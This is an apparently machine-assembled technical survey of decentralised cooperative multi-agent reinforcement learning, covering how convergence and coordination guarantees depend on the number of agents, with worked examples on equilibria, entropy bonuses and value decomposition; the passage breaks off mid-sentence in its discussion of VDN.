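# Decentralised multi-agent reinforcement learning: how coordination and convergence guarantees depend on the number of agents

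## Many agents, one shared reward: the setting

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning studies how several decision-makers, called agents, can learn by trial and error to act as a team. Each agent chooses its own actions, the environment responds to all the choices together, and one reward scores the whole team. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) models traffic signals, local epidemic controls and wireless users who share access points in this way. In the decentralised form, every agent has its own policy, usually a neural network, and no single program picks actions for everyone. Learning has been proved to converge in several such settings. The number of agents, N, can appear in more than one place in these proofs, and a bound that is informative for four agents may be too loose to use for four hundred.

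### The cooperative Markov game

A row of N machines, with one agent per machine, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The example comes from Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL*. At each time step a machine is either healthy (h = 1) or not (h = 0), and it carries a memory, m, of whether its agent serviced it on the previous step. These two numbers are the machine's local state, and the list of all N local states is the global state. Every agent then chooses an action a, which is 1 for service and 0 for leaving the machine alone. The list of all N choices is the joint action. A machine earns h − 0.20a, that is, one unit if it is healthy, less a fee of 0.20 if its agent services it. Its chance of being healthy on the next step is

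0.05 + 0.03h + 0.01a + 0.05h̄ + 0.75m̄,

where h̄ and m̄ are the averages of its neighbours' health and memory.

Servicing a machine does almost nothing for that machine but benefits a neighbouring one two steps later. In the long run, each machine earns about 0.05 per step if no agent ever pays for service and about 0.68 if every agent always pays.

A Markov game, the general form of this setting, consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, rewards, and a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and the joint action. It is cooperative when all agents maximise the same reward. Terminology varies between papers. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "identical-interest Markov game" and gives every agent the global state. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient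 for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) treats "cooperative Markov game" as another name for the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which each agent gets only its own partial observation.

The team aims to maximise J, the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the shared rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1; at γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Some papers instead use the undiscounted long-run average reward per time step as the objective.

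A local policy is the rule by which one agent picks its action, usually at random with probabilities that depend on what the agent observes. When the agents choose independently given their observations, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, and the joint policy is called a product policy. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected future reward after global state s and joint action a if all agents follow their current policies from then on. When the team's reward is built from one term per agent, as with the machines, each term has its own local Q-function. Only the reward is local, so a local Q-function can still depend on every agent's state and action. For example, machine 5's future health depends on machines 4 and 6, theirs on machines 3 and 7, and so on down the row.

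The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the current policy's average at that state. Suppose every agent services its machine with probability 1/2 and γ = 0.9. For a machine well inside a long row, servicing now rather than not raises the discounted total over all machines by about 0.46, so the advantage of servicing is half that, about +0.23. The same choice lowers that machine's own reward by about 0.18, so an agent that learned only from its own reward would learn to stop servicing.

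Policy gradient methods use these quantities to improve the policies directly. Write θᵢ for the parameters of agent i's policy πᵢ. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of J with respect to θᵢ is the expected value of

∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ) × Q(s, a).

The left factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. Agent i can compute it alone, but the right factor depends on all the agents. Replacing Q with the advantage makes gradient estimates less noisy without changing the gradient itself.

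Q is not known in advance, so an actor-critic method trains a critic to estimate it while also training the policies, which are called actors. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes the simplest version, in which the critic estimates V(s), the policy's average value at state s. The agents act, receive reward r and reach state s′. The critic computes δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is positive when the result is better than the critic predicted, and moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′). Each actor then moves its parameters along ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ) by an amount proportional to δ. On average, δ equals the advantage of the joint action. With a shared critic, all N agents receive the same δ, even though it depends on all of their actions.

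### Why one controller does not scale

A single controller that sees everything and chooses every agent's action would turn the team into one agent, for which mature theory exists. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 5 actions each, 2 agents have 25 joint actions and 10 agents have 9,765,625, whereas a product policy for the same 10 agents needs only 50 probabilities per state. The number of joint states also grows exponentially. Each machine in the row has 4 local states and 2 actions, so a table of Q-values for N machines needs 8ᴺ entries, which is about 17 million for 8 machines and about 6 × 10⁵⁷ for 64.

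Some methods avoid choosing from the full set of joint actions. Amato describes a transformer network that picks actions one agent at a time, each conditioned on the earlier picks, so the number of options it considers is the sum of the sizes of the agents' action sets, not their product. But every agent must know what its predecessors chose, which requires either a controller at run time or constant communication. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* that in sensor and transport networks a controller may not exist or may cost too much to install. A controller is also a communication bottleneck and a target for attack.

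Without a central controller, a team may do worse even when every agent sees the whole state. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that treating the team as one agent preserves the best achievable value, but independent agents may not reach it. For example, if "both left" and "both right" are equally good, one agent may settle on left and the other on right.

The problem becomes much harder when agents see only part of the state, because an agent may need to act on its whole history of observations. With 2 actions, 2 possible observations and 4 time steps, one agent has 15 possible histories and so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and two agents have more than a billion joint policies. According to Amato, solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, while the fully observed single-agent problem is P-complete.

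Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the loss on maintenance problems with four components, small enough to compare against a near-optimal centralised solution. When the system needed all four components to work, decentralised learners fell short of that solution by 0.3% on average. When any one working component was enough, the average gap was 10.3%. With redundancy, the agents must settle among themselves which component to keep in repair, which is a coordination problem like choosing between left and right.

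### What "decentralised" can mean

"Decentralised" can refer to at least three things: who trains the policies, who acts, and what each agent sees during training and execution. Amato classifies methods by the first two. Under centralised training for decentralised execution, the most common arrangement, the learning algorithm may use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies, but each trained policy uses only its own agent's information. Under decentralised training and execution, each agent learns from its own observations and actions and the joint reward.

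Theorists define decentralisation differently. The 2018 model of Zhang and colleagues is "fully decentralized" because each agent keeps its reward private, chooses its own actions and exchanges critic estimates only with its neighbours in a communication network, but every agent observes the global state and the full joint action. Qu and colleagues (2019) restrict information more, since each agent acts on its own local state alone. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, restrict communication more. They allow no messages, no shared random numbers and no view of other players' policies, but they let each player see the state.

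| Setting | What each agent acts on | What its learning uses |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised training, decentralised execution (Amato) | Own observation history | Anything, including the global state |
| Decentralised training and execution (Amato) | Own observation history | Own history and the joint reward |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | Global state | Global state, joint action, own reward, neighbours' critic estimates |
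| Qu and colleagues, 2019 | Own local state | States, actions and critics of agents within a few links |
| Yorulmaz and colleagues, partial feedback | Global state | States, own actions and own costs |

A result proved for one row of this table does not carry over to another. The critic in the 2018 model takes the global state and joint action. A machine that observes only itself cannot evaluate that critic, so the convergence theorem does not apply to such a machine. The 2019 result concerns the best use of policies based on one local state and does not compare them with policies based on more information.

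Several well-known "decentralised" algorithms rely on shared randomness, which is easy to overlook. Yorulmaz and colleagues note that these algorithms output a policy that works only if all players draw the same random index from the training history when they act. In games where each player has its own reward, players who share random bits can reach a weak form of equilibrium in polynomial time. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove, under a standard hardness conjecture, that no polynomial-time method exists for a closely related target when players don't share random bits. Their games are broader than shared-reward teams, so this hardness result does not automatically apply to teams.

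### Four places where N can enter

Memory is the most visible difficulty. As in the machine example, a Q-table grows exponentially in N. If the machines are in a row and each agent's critic covers only those within κ links, its table covers at most 2κ + 1 machines and stops growing with N. A neural critic that takes the global state replaces the exponential table with an input layer that grows in proportion to N, but the difficulty is then whether the network can represent the Q-function.

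An agent also needs samples, because it can learn the value only of situations that resemble ones it has met. Much of the theory on sample requirements concerns games in which players have different rewards, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the growth in samples the "curse of multi-agency". *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) studies one class of these games, in which each player guards against errors in the model of the environment. In the sample bound, it replaces the number of joint actions with the size of the largest single action set. For ten agents with five actions each, this reduces the factor from 9.8 million to 5. However, the bound is still proportional to the number of states. A row of ten machines has 4¹⁰, or about a million, states, and each added machine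 quadruples that number.

The number of updates can also grow with N. Gradient methods must take smaller steps, and therefore more of them, when the gradient can change quickly as the parameters change. The smoothness constant measures how quickly it can change. In the 2026 analysis by Zhang and colleagues, the bound on this constant works out to order N² for a reward summed over agents, provided that the time it takes for the starting state's influence to fade does not depend on N.

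The last place is the error floor, the part of an error bound that remains however long training runs. One source is cutting a critic off at κ links, because more data cannot restore the information this excludes. Another is using a critic with too few parameters to match the true Q-function. In the 2026 bound by Zhang and colleagues, longer training with suitably shrinking step sizes removes the error from finite data, but both of these errors remain.

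### Sum or average

Whether N appears in the floor can depend on a choice of units. The 2026 analysis by Zhang and colleagues defines the team's reward as the sum of the agents' rewards. Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward*, study the same kind of network but divide the sum by N. (The "average reward" in both titles is an average over time, which is a separate matter.)

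Both papers bound the error in one agent's gradient when critics ignore everything more than κ links away. Suppose this truncation changes each local Q-function by at most e. If the team's Q-function is the sum of the N local ones, the gradient error can reach N × e, times a constant for the policy class. If it is their average, the factor 1/N cancels the N, and the bound is e times the same constant. With 64 agents and e = 0.01, the same algorithm has a bound of 0.64 under the sum and 0.01 under the average, before multiplying by the constant.

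Averaging the reward does not make the problem easier. One machine's service decision changes the summed reward by about the same amount in a row of ten as in a row of a thousand, so its effect on the averaged reward shrinks as 1/N, and so does the gradient the agent is trying to estimate. Relative to that gradient, the error bound grows in proportion to N whether the reward is summed or averaged. Reducing it requires each critic to include machines farther away. If the truncation error halves with every extra link, 64 agents need six more links, which in a row adds twelve machines to each critic and multiplies its table by 8¹², about 69 billion.

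Accuracy targets need the same conversion. With 64 machines, a policy within 0.01 of the best averaged reward can fall short by up to 0.64 per step in total, almost as much as one well-run machine earns.

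## What a guarantee can promise: a stationary point, an equilibrium or the best team policy

A convergence theorem for a team shows that training approaches some set of joint policies, and theorems differ in how good those policies must be. The weakest common guarantee is convergence to stationary points, where the gradient of the shared objective J is zero, so no small change in the agents' parameters improves J to first order. A Nash equilibrium meets a stronger condition, that no agent can raise J by any change to its own policy while the others keep theirs. The Nash gap is the largest increase in J that any one agent could achieve this way, and it measures how far a joint policy is from equilibrium. A global optimum is a joint policy with the highest J in a stated class of policies.

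A global optimum over product policies is always a Nash equilibrium, and a Nash equilibrium is always a stationary point. These implications also hold approximately. For example, a team whose return is within ε of the best product policy's return has a Nash gap of at most ε, because no agent can raise the return above the best by changing only its own policy. The converses are false, and the 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues contains a small counterexample to each.

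The optimum also depends on which class of policies is being compared. When every agent sees the full state, the best product policy does as well as the best joint policy, because some deterministic joint policy is always optimal and every deterministic joint policy is a product policy. When agents see only part of the state, the best product policy may have a much lower return than a central controller could achieve.

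### An equilibrium worth half the optimum

Two agents each choose a or b, and the state never changes. The team earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b and 0 if they differ. Let p and q be the probabilities with which the two agents choose a. Then

J = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq.

The slope of J in p is 3q − 1 and the slope in q is 3p − 1. If p and q are both below 1/3, both slopes are negative, so gradient ascent lowers both probabilities until they reach zero. The agents then always play b and earn 1, half of what they could. If only one of them switches to a, the team earns nothing, so this corner is a Nash equilibrium.

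With small steps, the sum p + q changes at a rate of 3(p + q) − 2, so if it starts below 2/3, it keeps falling and the agents end at the inferior corner. This happens with probability 2/9 if p and q start at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. From p = q = 1/2, the agents reach the better corner.

A central learner has no such trap. It keeps one probability for each of the four joint actions, and its objective is 2x(a,a) + x(b,b), which is linear. From "always (b,b)", every bit of probability that it moves to (a,a) raises the reward. Independent agents cannot make that move. If each tries a with a small probability ε, they match on a with probability ε² and mismatch with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so J becomes 1 − 2ε + 3ε². This stays below 1 until ε exceeds 2/3. (Agents that choose in turn and condition on earlier choices can make the joint move.)

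With more agents, gradient ascent leads to the worse equilibrium from a wider range of starting policies. Suppose the team earns 2 if all N agents choose a, 1 if all choose b and 0 otherwise. If every agent chooses a with the same probability p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to each agent's own probability is 2pᴺ⁻¹ − (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. This slope is negative, which moves the agents towards b, when p is below 1/3 for two agents and below about 0.48 for ten. The threshold approaches 1/2 as N grows. Agents that start at p = 1/2 still have a slope towards a, but it is only 1/2ᴺ⁻¹, which is 0.5 for two agents and about 0.002 for ten. Noise in the gradient estimates can easily hide a slope that small.

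The trap can also occur with more than one state. Zhang and colleagues built a networked version in which two agents move between places A, B and C, and each agent's reward depends only on its own place and action. Waiting at A is safe and gives a reward of 1 per step. C gives a reward of 10, but an agent can get there from B only if its partner is also at B. If both agents always try to leave A, they receive 6.18 per step, against 1.87 if both always try to stay. Yet when both stay, each agent's slope towards leaving is −4.69, because an agent that leaves alone waits at B for a partner that rarely comes. Zhang and colleagues prove that policy gradient converges to staying from any start close enough to it.

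A team does not always stay at an inferior equilibrium. In an early experiment in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, two gradient learners typically moved first towards a suboptimal equilibrium in which one agent always took action b and the other acted more or less at random. Because their policies could approach probabilities of 0 and 1 but never reach them, the second agent kept a small incentive to commit to one action, and the pair eventually converged to the optimum. In the (b,b) corner of the two-agent game, by contrast, any change by one agent immediately lowers the reward.

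### A stationary point that is not an equilibrium

The second counterexample concerns an agent that cannot see what it needs to see. Agent 2 has no decisions to make. Its state is one of three positions in a row, L, M and R. Agent 1 chooses ℓ, which moves the state one place to the left, or r, which moves it one place to the right, and the state stays put at the ends. The team earns 1 per step at L or R and 0 at M. Agent 1 always receives the same uninformative observation, so its whole policy is one number, the probability p of choosing ℓ. The long-run reward works out to

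J(p) = (1 − 2p(1 − p)) / (1 − p(1 − p)).

At p = 1/2 the slope is zero and the team earns 2/3. At p = 1/4 it earns 10/13, or about 0.77, so agent 1 could improve by changing only its own policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Nash gap is at least 4/39, or about 0.10. The gap is actually 1/3, because an agent that almost always chooses ℓ keeps the state at L and earns nearly 1. No policy in this example earns less than the one at p = 1/2.

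At p = 1/2 the team spends a third of its time in each position, and choosing ℓ has an advantage of +1/3 at L, 0 at M and −1/3 at R. For an agent that cannot tell the positions apart, the gradient depends only on the average of these advantages, which is zero. A perfect critic with access to the full state would not help, because the policy still could not depend on the position.

The point p = 1/2 is a minimum of J, so any noise in the gradient would push the agent off it and uphill. But a softmax policy whose parameters all start at zero begins exactly there, so it would satisfy a theorem that bounds only the gradient before any training.

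Other stationary points do trap the learner. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) shows this with a single agent that moves between a left-hand and a right-hand state. Each step costs 1 if the agent stays on the left, 0 if it stays on the right and 2 if it switches. The agent cannot see which state it is in, so its policy is the probability θ of choosing "right". With a discount factor of 0.8 and a 0.6 chance of starting on the left, the expected discounted cost is 5.4 for always choosing left and 1.2 for always choosing right. But if an agent on the left chooses right just once, it incurs a cost of 2 to switch and another 2 to switch back, which is more than the cost of staying. The gradient at θ = 0 reflects only such single departures, because the probability of choosing right twice in a row is of order θ². Training that starts below about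 θ = 0.32 therefore ends at the policy that always chooses left.

Softmax parameters can also make the gradient small far from an equilibrium, even when agents see everything. The gradient with respect to a softmax parameter contains the factor p(1 − p), which is tiny whenever an agent is nearly certain of its choice. In the two-agent game, take p = 0.999 and q = 0.001. The agents almost always mismatch and earn 0.003, and the gradient's length is also only about 0.003. Yet agent 2 could add almost 2 by switching to a. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the gradient in softmax parameters for training without any added bonus, where each critic ignores distant agents. A small value of that bound therefore does not by itself show that the team is near an equilibrium.

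### When stationary points are equilibria

The conditions that close this gap come from work on Markov potential games. In such a game, whenever one agent alone changes its policy, a single function, the potential, changes by exactly as much as that agent's expected reward. A team with a shared reward always qualifies, with J as the potential, so theorems about these games apply to it. The condition is harder to meet when agents have separate rewards. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-state game in which no action affects anyone's immediate reward. One agent earns 2 in the first state and the other earns 2 in the second, so they compete over where to go next, and the game has no potential.

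*Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) proves that stationary points and Nash equilibria coincide under three conditions: every agent sees the full state, each agent stores a separate probability for every state and action, and every state has a positive chance of a visit under every joint policy. (With stored probabilities, a stationary point can also lie at the edge of the allowed range, if no allowed direction leads uphill.)

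The proof fixes the other agents' policies and treats them as part of the environment, so agent i faces a single-agent problem. In that problem, agent i's gain from any policy change is at most a constant times the best first-order improvement available to it. If no first-order improvement exists, agent i is already playing a best response. With a single agent, the same inequality implies that every stationary point is a global optimum, but with several agents it only bounds the gain from changing one agent's policy at a time.

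The two-agent game has exactly three stationary points of this kind: the two corners where the agents agree, worth 2 and 1, and p = q = 1/3, worth 2/3. All three are equilibria. *Gradient play in stochastic games* also shows that strict equilibria, where any agent that changes its policy alone loses reward, are local maxima of the potential, while equilibria in which every agent gives every action a positive probability are saddle points. Gradient ascent can therefore settle at either corner but is unlikely to stay at p = q = 1/3. The theorem guarantees that training converges to a strict equilibrium if it starts within a certain radius of it. When all agents have the same number of actions, this guaranteed radius shrinks as 1/N², whether the equilibrium is good or bad.

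Several papers bound the time to reach an equilibrium. In the table, |S| is the number of global states, and the mismatch coefficient measures how much policies differ in how often they visit each state. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2022) gives its results as Nash regret, which is the largest Nash gap of any agent at each training iteration, averaged over all iterations.

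| Result | Cost of reaching a Nash gap of ε | Explicit dependence on N and the states |
|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues, exact gradients | Order 1/ε² iterations | N × \|S\| × the mismatch coefficient squared |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games*, exact gradients | Order 1/ε² iterations | Sum of the agents' action counts × \|S\| × the mismatch coefficient squared |
| *Gradient play in stochastic games*, samples | Order 1/ε⁶ samples | N × a polynomial in \|S\| |
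| Ding and colleagues, exact gradients | Order 1/ε² iterations | No explicit \|S\| |
| Ding and colleagues, linear function approximation | Order 1/ε⁵ samples | Allows infinitely many states |

The agents' bound contains the sum of the action counts, which grows in proportion to N, whereas the corresponding bound for a central learner contains their product, which grows exponentially. However, the central learner's bound guarantees a global optimum, while the agents' bound guarantees only some equilibrium, which may be the inferior one.

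The linear factor also accounts for only a small part of the growth. With a uniform starting distribution, the mismatch coefficient can be as large as |S|, and the bound contains its square, so the factors that depend on the states can reach |S|³. For the row of ten machines, that is about 10¹⁸. The bound of Ding and colleagues has no explicit factor |S|, but it still depends on how well the starting distribution covers the states that policies visit. The choice between summed and averaged rewards also matters, because the theorems assume that rewards lie in a fixed range. Dividing a summed reward by N to fit that range also divides the tolerance by N, so the bound of Leonardos and colleagues grows as N³, not counting growth in |S|.

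Most of these results show that the Nash gap is small for some policy met during training, or on average over training, but they don't identify which iterate is good. *Gradient play in stochastic games* shows that an iterate picked at random has a squared gap of at most 3ε² with probability at least 2/3. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves that the last iterate converges for a method that rescales the gradient to account for the shape of the policy space, but this result is asymptotic and gives no rate. Nash regret remains the usual target. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (2026) bounds it in games where a potential function need only match the agents' incentives approximately.

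### Why a general optimality guarantee is out of reach

In the two-agent game, the optimum is easy to compute, and only independent gradient steps fail to reach it. The same holds for any fully observed team whose members know the rules of the environment, because each agent can solve the centralised problem by itself and play its part of the solution, provided that all agents break ties in the same way.

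That shortcut is unavailable under partial observation. Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly over a finite horizon is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that this already holds for two agents. When the agents' observations together reveal the full state, its proof requires at least three agents. Because P and NEXP are known to differ, no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time. Unlike the intractability implied by NP-hardness, this conclusion does not depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ. According to *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), the time required in practice may be doubly exponential.

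The jump in difficulty thus comes with the second agent, so keeping the team small does not avoid it. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that letting agents exchange information did not change the worst-case complexity of any class of problems they considered, though they also identified special classes that algorithms can solve in polynomial time. A guarantee of global optimality for partially observing agents is therefore likely to rely on special structure or to require exponential computation that may not be obvious.

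### Adding entropy until one peak remains

Zhang and colleagues recover a global guarantee by adding an entropy bonus to the objective. The bonus rewards each agent for keeping its choices random. In each local state the entropy is −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is largest when the agent chooses uniformly. The bonus sums this over agents and local states with fixed weights ω, then multiplies the total by a strength ι. Theorists more often weight each state by how often the team visits it, but fixed weights are more common in practice. Each agent can compute its part of the extra gradient exactly from its own policy, and the critics don't change.

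J can have several peaks as a function of the action probabilities, but its upward curvature in any direction is at most L. The weighted entropy curves downwards everywhere, by at least the smallest weight ω_min. If ιω_min exceeds L, the sum of J and ι times the weighted entropy curves downwards in every direction, so it has a single peak.

Their Theorem 5 shows that the last iterate's expected shortfall from this peak then shrinks geometrically, down to an error floor set by the critics' limited features and by the agents left out of the critics. The theorem assumes that every action's probability stays at or above δ throughout training, and it compares the learned policy only with product policies that meet the same condition. The convergence rate is proportional to δ²(ιω_min − L).

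The two-agent game has one state, so ω_min = 1. The largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of J gives a curvature bound of 2. With ι = 2, each agent's slope is 3p − 1 + 2 ln((1 − p)/p), which reaches zero at p = q ≈ 0.60. The team then earns 0.88, less than the 1 it earns at the inferior corner. Counting only changes that keep each agent's probabilities summing to one lowers the curvature bound to 1.5. With that smaller weight, the optimum moves to p = q ≈ 0.66 and the team earns 0.98, still below 1.

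At least in this game, a moderate entropy bonus works much better than the theorem guarantees, so the weakness is more in the guarantee than in the method. The proof uses a lower bound on entropy's curvature, but with two actions the curvature is always at least twice that bound. A direct calculation shows that the regularised game has a single peak for any ι above 0.75. Near that value, the optimum is p = q ≈ 0.91 and earns about 1.66.

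The certificate becomes harder to obtain as agents are added. Zhang and colleagues bound L by

2N r̄ (Σ|Aᵢ|) M(1 + 2M),

where r̄ is the largest reward of one agent, |Aᵢ| is the number of actions of agent i, and M is at least about 2 and grows as the system takes longer to forget its starting state. With equal action sets, this grows as N², even if M does not depend on N. For the row of machines, r̄ is 1, each agent has two actions, and ω_min can be at most 1/4 because there are four local states. The condition then requires ι to be at least about 160N², or about 10,000 for eight machines. The bonus can be worth about 7,000 to each agent, while its machine earns at most 1 per step. The policy that maximises the total is practically a coin toss.

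Part of this growth comes from a loose bound, but some of it would remain with a tight one. In the N-agent version of the two-action game, where the reward never exceeds 2, the curvature of J reaches N − 1 near the corner where every agent plays a. For ten agents, the theorem therefore requires ι to be at least about 9. The regularised optimum is then almost exactly p = 1/2, and the team's expected reward is 0.003.

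The result is even worse in the three-position example. The reward there is symmetric around p = 1/2, so once the bonus is strong enough to leave a single peak, that peak is at p = 1/2. The theorem still holds, but the policy that is optimal for the regularised objective has the lowest reward of all. Zhang and colleagues say the bonus will not suit every problem, since their guarantee requires it to be strong.

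### Testing a policy for several steps at a time

DeWeese and Qu keep the original objective but change how training evaluates policies. The learner uses gradient updates to adjust a probability distribution over complete deterministic joint policies. It draws one policy from this distribution, follows it for k time steps and then draws again. In their left-right example, the agent can now compare staying left with going right several times in a row, and k = 3 is enough to remove the trap.

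Their main theorem covers every stationary point of this modified objective. A policy drawn from the resulting distribution has an expected cost at most

8γᵏ g_max / (1 − γ)

above that of the best deterministic policy in the class, where g_max is the largest cost of one step. Without sampling error, gradient descent reaches this level with an additional error that shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates. With γ = 0.9, k = 64 brings the bound below 1% of g_max/(1 − γ), the largest total cost possible. The bound also contains no mismatch coefficient, unlike those for Markov potential games. After training, the team draws one deterministic policy and keeps it, so the agents need to agree on a random draw only once.

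This method resolves both counterexamples. In the two-agent game, a distribution over the four deterministic joint policies is equivalent to the central learner's policy, so the trap disappears even at k = 1. In the three-position example, the only deterministic policies are "always ℓ" and "always r", and each misses the reward on at most one step.

The bound depends on the number of agents only through g_max, and only if costs add up over agents. The distribution, however, grows with the number of agents, because it needs one probability for every joint deterministic policy. A machine that sees its own four local states and has two actions has 16 deterministic policies. Eight machines have 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, joint policies, and each further machine multiplies the number by 16. Because of this exponential growth, the method can come close to the optimum under partial observation without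 contradicting the hardness results. DeWeese and Qu suggest using diffusion models, a kind of generative neural network, to represent the distribution compactly. Their simulations cover only small examples, and their theorems assume exact gradients and a known environment.

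## Splitting the team's value into one part per agent

The policy distribution of DeWeese and Qu and an ordinary table of Q-values both grow exponentially with the number of agents. Splitting the team's value into one part per agent can make them smaller, but only if each part is small and the parts together stay close to the true value.

The two-agent game with two equilibria is a useful test for every split. It pays 2 for (a,a), 1 for (b,b) and 0 otherwise. If each agent picks a or b with probability 1/2, the average reward is V = (2 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.75. Since the state never changes, future rewards add the same amount to every joint action, so the calculations below include only the reward from a single step.

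### Adding up local Q-functions

Suppose the team's reward is a sum of local rewards, r = r₁ + … + r_N. For any fixed joint policy,

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + … + Q_N(s, a),

because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds however the agents interact, but by itself it saves nothing, since each local Q-function may still need the whole state and joint action. In the two-agent game, crediting each agent with half of the reward gives two tables of four numbers in place of one.

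In *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025), agent i's local Q-function depends only on the agents found by tracing influence backwards in time from agent i's reward. This search collects the agents whose states and actions enter that reward, the agents who affect those agents' next states, and the agents whom any of them observe when choosing actions.

The search can reach every agent even when each has few links. For example, N agents could be arranged in a line, with each one affecting only its left-hand neighbour's state and observing only that neighbour. Physical influence then travels left. Influence also travels right, because each agent reacts to what it observes on its left, so every local Q-function depends on all N agents.

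On a resource-allocation problem with nine warehouses, where the search stopped early, critics limited to the necessary agents reached an average reward of −0.24 after 6,000 iterations, against −0.78 for critics that used every agent's information. Syed and Bai also tested a ring of 40 warehouses in which every local Q-function depends on every agent. Their method scored −13.7, against −18.1 for MADDPG, a standard method with centralised critics. Smaller inputs cannot explain that gain, because no agent was left out of the critics' inputs. A likelier cause is that each critic had to predict only one agent's reward.

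*Scalable and Sample Efficient Distributed Policy Gradient Algorithms in Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Liu, Wei and Ying, 2022) studies a case in which the search always stops after one link. In the paper's reward-coupled games, an agent's reward depends on its neighbours' states and actions, but its next state depends only on its own state and action. One example is a set of wireless devices that send packets to shared access points. A device's queue depends on its own arrivals and transmissions, while its throughput depends on whether a neighbour transmits at the same time and causes a collision.

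If every agent also acts on its local state alone, nothing outside a neighbourhood can affect that neighbourhood's future, so agent i's local Q-function depends only on i and its neighbours. The policy gradient splits in the same way, and agent i needs only its own and its neighbours' local Q-functions to compute its part. Both conditions matter. The row of machines doesn't meet the first, because a machine's health depends on whether agents serviced its neighbours. If agents in a reward-coupled game also acted on their neighbours' states, influence would spread beyond the neighbourhood and the split would no longer be exact.

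The critic's table still grows exponentially with the size of the neighbourhood. If all N devices share one access point, each neighbourhood is the whole team. N also appears in the convergence bound, which guarantees only an approximate stationary point. After T policy updates, the error bound is proportional to N/√T times the sizes of the largest local state and action sets, so doubling the team takes four times as many updates to guarantee the same tolerance. Liu and colleagues average the team's reward over agents, so a fixed tolerance also becomes easier to meet as N grows, even if the policy is no better.

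### Parts that need only one agent's state and action

The smallest useful part is a function Qᵢ(sᵢ, aᵢ) of one agent's own state and action. Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, prove exactly when such parts add up to the true Q-function of a fixed policy. They assume that each agent's reward depends on its own state and action. For two agents A and B, let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one combination of states and actions to the next. The split is exact for every choice of local rewards if and only if

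P = x₁(P_A⁽¹⁾ ⊗ P_B⁽¹⁾) + … + x_K(P_A⁽ᴷ⁾ ⊗ P_B⁽ᴷ⁾),

where each product ⊗ describes two agents that move independently, and the weights x sum to 1 but may be negative. Chen and Peng call such a system separable and any other system entangled, by analogy with quantum physics.

Separable agents need not be independent. Suppose a ride-hailing platform gives each order to one of two drivers by tossing a coin. The drivers' actions are perfectly correlated, since exactly one of them takes the order, but the system is separable because it is an equal mixture of two systems in which the drivers are independent. In one, driver A works while B idles, and in the other, B works while A idles. If the platform instead chose the driver based on both drivers' locations, the system could be entangled.

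Separability implies that an agent's next state and action depend only on its own current state and action, once the other agent's future is averaged out. The machines are far from meeting this condition. With two machines, the other machine's health and memory can change a machine's chance of being healthy by 0.80, so any model that ignores the neighbour must be wrong about that chance by at least 0.40 in some case.

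Chen and Peng bound the error of the split by

4γE(r_A + r_B) / (1 − γ)²,

where r_A and r_B are the largest local rewards and E is the distance from P to the nearest separable system. For the two machines with γ = 0.9, E is at least 0.40 and the bound is at least 288. Two machines can never earn more than 20 in total, so the bound is useless here. The split itself also fails in the way that matters most, because parts learned from local rewards would teach every agent to stop servicing.

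Chen and Peng prove a better result for index policies, which score each agent by its own state and activate the agents with the highest scores. For these policies, the error of the split grows only in proportion to √N. Because the team's total reward grows in proportion to N, the relative error shrinks as agents are added. The theorem is about evaluating a given policy, and does not show that using these approximate values to improve policies leads to a good one.

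### Additive and monotonic decomposition

Often the team has a single shared reward and no local rewards to learn from. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) introduced VDN, which trains one network per agent so that the sum

Q_tot = Q₁(o₁, a₁) + … + Q_N(o_N, a_N)

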